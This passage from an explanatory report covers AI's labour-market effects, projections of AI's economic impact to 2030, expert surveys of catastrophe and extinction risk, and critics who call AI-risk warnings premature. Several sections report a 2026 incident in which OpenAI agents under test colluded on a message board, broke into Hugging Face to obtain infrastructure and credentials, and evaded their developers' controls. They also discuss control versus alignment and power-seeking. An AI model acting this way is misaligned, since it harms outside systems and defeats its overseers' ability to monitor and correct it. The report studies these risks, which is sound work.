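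Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reached a different result in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no difference in earnings or hours between people who used chatbots and similar people who did not, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations too, but employers that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the decline.

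Both studies may be right. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work, and many of the Danish employers had only encouraged staff to use a chatbot. A firm that recruits AI specialists is probably changing its work much more. Such firms may also differ in other ways, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic.

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen further in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer people were leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

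Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among the most recent American graduates in June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They used the same months because unemployment among new graduates always rises in summer. They found no significant increase, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This does not contradict the payroll data, since a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and not count as unemployed.

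Overall American unemployment was 4.2% in June, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market yet. In a slightly less reassuring global survey by S&P Global, the share of firms reporting that AI had cut jobs was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had added them. The survey counted firms, not jobs, so it gives little idea of how many people were affected.

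Some occupations are probably getting harder for young people to enter, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. That is a serious problem for them, but employers and governments are still a long way from not needing workers.

### Who is receiving the gains?

Workers often say that AI saves them time, but this has not yet changed their pay much. In the Danish workplaces that did most to support chatbots, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Most chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

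The effect on national productivity may still be too small to notice. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to about 14% of people's work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. If AI makes that work 35% more productive, workers' output rises by about half a percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that productivity often dips after a new technology arrives, because companies first have to reorganise around it.

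The evidence on concentration is less direct. A few companies develop the most capable models, but a company can dominate a market without keeping most of the benefit. An AI developer may pay much of its revenue to chipmakers and electricity suppliers, while its customers gain from cheaper work. High revenue at a few AI companies would therefore be a warning sign, but it would not show how much of the total gain their owners had kept.

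The richest tenth of American households own the large majority of company shares, so a general shift of income from wages to profits would increase inequality even if thousands of companies shared the profits.

### Anthropic's projections for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm. They built an economic model and ran it with three sets of assumptions about how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how often it replaces workers. They give no probabilities for the resulting projections.

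| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Employment in office and professional jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so today's mild employment figures are compatible with any of them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes McCrory, one of the paper's authors, as saying the scenarios are "not predetermined".

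The model leaves out several things that could make the future better or worse, including financial crises, political decisions and fast progress in robotics. It also largely leaves out how AI-assisted research could speed up automation. If AI speeds up its own development as much as some forecasters expect, even the extreme scenario could be too mild.

### When does a smaller share leave people worse off?

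Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise, if the economy grows fast enough. Suppose an economy without AI has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. In the extreme scenario, total income is 132 and labour's share falls to 45%. Workers together still earn about 60, as they would have without AI, while the owners receive about 72 instead of 40.

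Workers do worse if companies cannot quickly build the data centres and other equipment they want, because the owners of existing equipment can then charge more for it. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with a much less flexible supply of capital, GDP rose by only 21% and labour's share of GDP fell to 41%. Total wages would then be about 50, on a scale where GDP before the rise is 100.

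The next table shows what happens to the workers under different arrangements for ownership and tax. The ownership and tax figures are invented.

| | No AI | Extreme scenario | Extreme scenario with scarce capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 132 | 121 |
| Workers' income if they own no capital | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Workers' income if they own 30% of capital | 72 | 82 | 71 |
| Workers' income if they own no capital but receive a quarter of the owners' gains through tax | 60 | 68 | 58 |

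If workers own 30% of the capital, they gain in the extreme scenario and almost break even when capital is scarce. If they own none, they need tax-funded transfers to avoid losing, and when capital is scarce those transfers would have to equal about a third of the owners' gains. Even the workers who get richer see their share of total income fall from 72% to 62%, which is an example of relative disempowerment.

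Averages also hide large differences between workers. In the extreme scenario, total pay in office and professional jobs is 31% lower than it would have been without AI, while other workers gain nearly the same amount. Fully compensating the workers who lose pay would take about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

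*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about wages. It estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised countries is above the level at which wages would be highest, so technology that reduced that share could raise pay. That conclusion holds in a competitive economy, but not necessarily if companies use market power to keep wages down. The paper also warns that democracy could become less stable if workers own little capital.

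The hardest case comes later, if AI takes over nearly everything. If the economy tripled to 300 but labour's share fell to 5%, wages would be 15, a quarter of what they were. The country could easily afford to make up the difference with a tax of about 16% on the owners' income. But the people who needed the money would have to rely on their votes, because they would have no work to withhold and would pay little tax, and the government might not need them as soldiers.

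### Can votes and new work protect people?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers a special kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that the income from automation has to go somewhere and governments can redistribute it. It says other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and possibly a basic income or an investment account for everyone.

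Pensioners are an encouraging precedent because they have political power without being economically useful. Most of them no longer work, and armies don't recruit them, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them because they vote. But pensioners live in societies that still need everyone else, and they have working relatives who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether voting would protect people as well if nearly all of them were no longer needed as workers or soldiers.

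Setting up the arrangements early would therefore help. Norway had strong institutions before the oil money arrived, and a public fund that already owned shares in AI companies would not have to win a new political fight each year. But ownership is not a complete safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

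New tasks for people might also make much of this unnecessary. Korinek and colleagues cite earlier research that found new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and replaced about half of the automated tasks over the next thirty years. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the technology had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking what the AI had written. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which is more pessimistic than any of these findings.

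Forecasts of job loss also have a poor record. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, whereas AI might learn the new tasks as quickly as people do. That would be a break with the past, but employment data so far show little sign of it.

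### How would anyone know that it was too late?

Dependence on a technology can be permanent without being a disaster. No rich country could give up electricity, and a long national blackout would kill many people, yet dependence on it did not end self-government. Voters can still make governments regulate power companies. Electricity made workers more productive, but it could not replace civil servants or soldiers. If AI remains a tool, dependence on it may be similar. The danger comes from AI that replaces the people whose cooperation institutions need.

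Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a similar reliance on AI companies as a sign of the intelligence curse. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so such reliance would show only that people had lost some leverage.

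Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major business decisions that AI mostly makes, and whether laws have become too complicated for people to understand. These would show how far AI had replaced people, but not whether people could still change course.

A more direct test would be to try reversing the dependence. A ministry could run for a week without its AI systems. If it failed because the staff were out of practice, the dependence would be costly but reversible, since people can be retrained. Voters could also elect a government that promised to tax AI companies heavily or take back some decisions from AI. If nothing changed, that would be worrying but not conclusive, since elected governments break promises for many reasons and a later one might succeed.

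We could call the dependence irreversible only if we had evidence that attempts to reverse it kept failing for reasons people could not remove. The government would have to be able to fund and defend itself without its citizens' cooperation. People would have to lack the skills to run essential services and any way of relearning them. Other countries would have to be unable or unwilling to help, perhaps because any country that used less AI would quickly fall under the power of those that used more.

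No country meets these conditions today. Even the richest oil states need people to run their hospitals and serve in their armies, and American workers still receive about 60% of the country's income.

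## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from far below 1% to about 80%. Experts do disagree that much, but many were also answering different questions. Some estimates are for a $100 billion loss and others for the end of humanity, and the deadline may be 2030 or 2100, or there may be none.

### What risk specialists expect by 2030

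*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Sharing reasons clears up disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, and anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to sway the others. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

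Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each was. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

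On the assumption that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They then repeated the exercise on the assumption that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the average answers for five of the most serious risks:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
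|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |

The estimates fell for every risk, but none fell below 5%. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%. The largest estimates had the most room to fall, which may partly explain why some fell more than others. It doesn't explain why the estimate for competition fell by about 10 points and the one for concentration of power by only 7, since they started at nearly the same level. These experts may have thought that slowing a race would be easier than breaking up a monopoly. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

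The threshold for catastrophe is also lower than the word suggests. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, but New Orleans survived. The researchers set the financial threshold at $10 billion when they first tested the survey, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. A 21% chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't mean a 21% chance of a million deaths, let alone irreversible harm. The experts gave one figure for all kinds of harm, so nobody can work out how much of it concerned deaths.

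### Why nobody can add up the 18 risks

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe by 2030 is almost certain because 18 risks are each at 10% or more. They didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the risks are probably correlated.

Suppose each of the 18 risks has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes is 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one is about 85%. If a single event would cause all 18, the chance is only 10%.

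The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the risks share causes. In a hypothetical example, AI has a 25% chance of progressing very fast. Each risk has a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, and a 2% chance if progress is slower. The overall chance for each risk is still 10% (0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 2%), but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 48% instead of 85%, because the catastrophes cluster in the futures with fast progress.

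Some categories also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two would count one disaster twice. Taken at face value, the averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

Katja Grace has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, and describes the methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, most of them academics. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. Nearly three-quarters wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

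This question covers only outcomes that are permanent by definition, so it comes much closer to measuring existential risk than the Delphi study does. But its main version has no deadline, so someone who answers 10% could be thinking of a disaster in 2030 or in 2300. It also doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment, and Grace suspects many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind.

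The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad, depending on how the question was worded. For the question without a deadline, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 16.2%. People can therefore make the field sound calm or frightened by choosing which of the two figures to quote.

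Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that this does not explain the median estimate of 5%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

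But if people who have barely thought about the subject give much the same number as everyone else, the number may come more from general unease than from analysis.

Who ends up in the sample can make a large difference in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a nearly identical question before the event began, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, but they also answered more than two years later, and the question was worded slightly differently.

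Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats did not dominate the answers, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%.

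### Individual estimates

Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is considerably more alarming than the similar figure typically given in Grace's latest survey. It covers only ten years and, according to McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, refers only to everyone dying, not to the broader category of disempowerment. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

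Alexander collects several higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Paul Christiano once gave even odds of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. His estimate is conditional on AI reaching that level and doesn't include a date. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, isn't worried.

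In September 2026 Christiano made a less precise but more urgent claim. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The claim has no number or date, so it will be hard to check.

These people know the subject well, but a list of them can't show what a typical expert thinks, because journalists don't write articles about researchers who put the chance of extinction at 0.5%. Alexander is rebutting the charge that the warnings are a commercial plot, which only requires examples of worried experts with nothing to sell.

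### The gap between experts and forecasters

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists in AI and other dangers with superforecasters, people who have an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but the gap hardly narrowed.

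A newer panel has asked similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

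| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the rapid figure for 2030 is far below the Delphi study's 21.5%. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, because a tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe.

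In this survey, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts disagreed more in 2022 about whether the harm would grow to the point of killing everyone.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

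Nobody can check the extinction forecasts yet, but many forecasts about AI's abilities can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A reader who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

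Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The researchers in Grace's December 2024 survey, whose answers about extinction people now quote, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early.

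These errors are less independent than they look. A forecaster who made the single mistake of expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to fade would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and the companies' revenue. Todd admits he made a version of this mistake. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Does faster progress mean the danger was underestimated?

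People who underestimated AI's progress may have underestimated its danger too, but not necessarily. Todd's scores mainly concern forecasts of how fast AI will improve, whereas a forecast of catastrophe also depends on what happens if it does, including whether people can control it and whether governments react in time.

The panel's figures for 2100 show how much the speed of AI progress alone can affect a risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster accepts 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, ignoring anything in between. If the forecaster first gave rapid progress a 25% chance, the overall risk was 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the events of 2026 raise that chance to 75%, the risk becomes 8%. This is a serious increase, but the forecaster has learned nothing new about how dangerous rapid progress would be. Another forecaster, who expected governments to respond well to early disasters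 and so put the risk at 0.5% at any speed, would have no reason to change the estimate.

Kokotajlo's scenario, "AI 2027", was among the most accurate forecasts of the pace of AI progress, so his views on pace deserve extra weight. But his 80% estimate also depends on whether AI would want to kill everyone and would succeed, which benchmarks don't measure. Superforecasters did worst on pace, but they earned their reputation on political questions, which have more in common with how institutions respond to a threat.

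The two judgements are partly linked, however. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. It therefore seems right to revise most older estimates upwards, but how far depends on other evidence, such as whether agents keep evading their developers' controls.

### What are these numbers worth?

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to collect all the events to which they gave a 10% chance and see whether about one in ten happened. This cannot work for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts. Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over the next decade, another gives it 1%, and you trust them equally at first. If humanity survives the decade, the pessimist's share of your trust should fall only from 50%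 to about 48%.

Smaller disasters are a better test of forecasters. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of the event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. That implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031. With several such questions, people could find out which forecasters are well calibrated. But skill at predicting infrastructure failures might not carry over to predicting the end of civilisation.

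The wording of a question can also change the answers in ways it shouldn't. In 2023 Grace's team randomly assigned researchers to different versions of a question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. The second figure shouldn't be higher, because it covers only one of the causes included in the first. The effect was much larger in an experiment connected with the 2022 tournament. When people were first shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower.

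AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems a good reason to trust the difference between 5% and almost nothing, but it gives less reason to trust the difference between 5% and 10%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the question itself, arguing that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Survey results can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as experts' estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

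The Delphi experts have their own selection problem. Some nominated themselves, they are specialists in risk rather than in forecasting, and each rated only the dangers in their own field. A person who thinks AI-enabled weapons are a minor problem is unlikely to have spent years studying them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a loose standard, which estimates of 2% and 20% would meet.

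Grace defends asking anyway on the grounds that governments cannot avoid guessing. They have to decide whether the danger is large enough to justify slowing AI companies down, and either choice relies on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes down a probability. The surveys have at least disproved the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, and that holds even if every individual number is badly off.

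People who agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still make different decisions, because they differ in how much risk they will accept. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the national security practitioners surveyed put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Some of them may think a catastrophe is likely, while others may think it very unlikely but still too likely to accept.

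## Why do critics call the warnings premature?

Few of the best-known critics think AI is harmless. Some expect machines to eventually overtake people but doubt that this would kill everyone. Others accept that today's agents are dangerous but think the people raising the alarm want the wrong remedy. A smaller group considers the whole danger close to imaginary. A rebuttal to one of these positions may not apply to the others.

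Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired opposing conclusions, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% for conclusions about AI and jobs. But the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts.

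LeCun, for example, told the podcast that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that new AI methods spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, compared the task to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. The two agreed about the current state of the technology but not about where it would lead. Guests on one podcast don't represent the whole field, but if this pattern is general, the Hugging Face attack could not have settled the dispute, because people can agree on every detail of it and still disagree about what will follow.

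### How normal is AI?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI will change society over decades, while institutions adapt, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

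Critics who call the warnings premature distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and adoption, in which people change how they work. Invention can be very fast. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because developers could add cars to the road only as quickly as safety allowed. Adoption can be slower still. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

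Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. For people to lose control, AI has to become more capable, and that capability has to turn into power over the world. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can prevent the second step, so they try to give AI goals that would make its power harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that power by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan was still making this distinction between capability and power in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

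Some critics recommend policies for resilience, which means preparing to limit damage when it comes. They oppose nonproliferation, which means restricting who may have powerful models, because it concentrates power in a few companies and can deprive defenders of useful tools.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the best reply to the argument about speed. Hospitals rarely install modern AI to predict which patients will fall ill, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval. The most eager users therefore set the pace of adoption. Moreover, an AI takeover would depend on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by dentists and farmers, and AI companies use their own models immediately.

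The economic half of the thesis still looks sound. Employment figures in 2026 show the slow, uneven effects that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Another critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that slow adoption reflects institutions much more than the technology, which could take decades to spread and still be unprecedented. That seems right, but having decades to prepare would help a great deal.

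### What the 2026 incidents did to this thesis

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a model that no customer had used. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that a system pursuing its goal too literally would misbehave early, in an unimportant setting, and that this would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in June and let the test continue.

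In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They attribute this to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so that a model may hack expertly long before it could run an office. They now think it plausible that agents will shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, and they want urgent action.

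These critics still hold their main thesis. They think the incidents show that trouble appears gradually, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. They would make companies liable for what their agents do, and they think extra money would do more good in research on controlling agents than in research on aligning them. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is dangerous in endless ways. They would identify particular dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

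This is a reasonable interpretation of what happened in July, but it depends on people noticing the early trouble. OpenAI missed it for two months, and the next group of agents may try harder to hide.

Their claims have also become narrower. The 2025 guide said that controlling AI without aligning it was not "particularly hard", but the 2026 essay says that controlling agents is not a solved problem. The guide also said that the thesis would hold even if AI began improving itself. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. METR's later finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this exception more important.

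It is harder to say which side Mythos supports. Project Glasswing gave defenders a powerful tool before attackers had it, as advocates of resilience recommend. But defenders had that head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else, the kind of restriction Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Their objection is more convincing against permanent restrictions than against one that lasts a few months while people fix their software.

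### Pinker's objections about intelligence

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, was sceptical of AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because he considers debates a poor way to find the truth, and he published his arguments as an open letter. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

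Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it cannot know more about the world than it has learned by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no such theory. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that models will eventually surpass people. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together in humans, in rats and across animal species, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets. The AI Futures Project compares intelligence to size, which is hard to judge between a person and a snake 40 feet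 long and six inches wide, but obvious between a person and a jumbo jet.

The comparison between generations of AI is weaker evidence of a single general ability than Alexander suggests. Modern cars are faster, safer and more economical than cars from 1960 because manufacturers worked on everything at once, not because cars have a single underlying ability that increased. AI companies also work on everything at once. However, the danger doesn't depend on a single general ability, because a model that surpassed everyone at hacking, planning and persuasion would be dangerous even if it could not do simple physical tasks.

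Narayanan and Kapoor make the related objection that no AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. In chess, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess depends on sheer speed and most work does not. But predicting the shapes of proteins does not depend mainly on speed either, and AI reached about 90% accuracy at it after people had stalled at around 40%.

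Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2019 Pinker doubted that the models would get much better. In 2022 he doubted that larger ones would stop making elementary mistakes, such as miscounting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker's record is a good reason to discount his judgement of how fast AI improves, but it has little bearing on what an AI would try to do.

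His point about experiments holds up better. Biology and robotics still depend on slow physical tests, so the need for experiments protects the world more against an engineered plague than against a cyberattack. But it doesn't protect against an AI that knows enough to do harm without being all-knowing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were wrong about how OpenAI was scoring them.

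### Would an intelligent machine want power?

Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. In his view, people have both traits because they evolved in competition with one another. He saw no reason for engineers, who design AI for other purposes, to give it a desire for power.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012, is that an AI could seek power as a means to other goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and access, and harder to reach after being switched off. The July attack gives this some support, because many of the agents joined partly to obtain infrastructure or credentials, though nobody had given them a desire for status. But some agents ended their own runs to help the others, which is the opposite of what a drive for self-preservation would produce. So Pinker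 is right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate, but an AI without that wish could still interfere with other people's computers.

He also found it implausible that engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Companies do test their models, but in July the damage happened during testing.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of "AI 2027", in which an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, which the scenario's writers had called the single most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the killing in the scenario happens in 2030, so 2027 will test how quickly AI improves, not whether it turns on people. Pinker also cites Alexander's estimates of one in five and one in three for the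 chance that AI wipes out humanity. Those estimates cover every route to extinction, so making one detailed route look absurd lowers them only slightly, unless the other routes have the same fault.

### Marcus and the missing route to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, thinks the other warnings share a fault. Even if machines become superintelligent and hostile and nobody can unplug them, he argues, someone still has to explain how they would kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that he has never seen anyone in the doom camp answer this with sophistication. He calls the part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that addresses the question weak and unconvincing, and complains that people who predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

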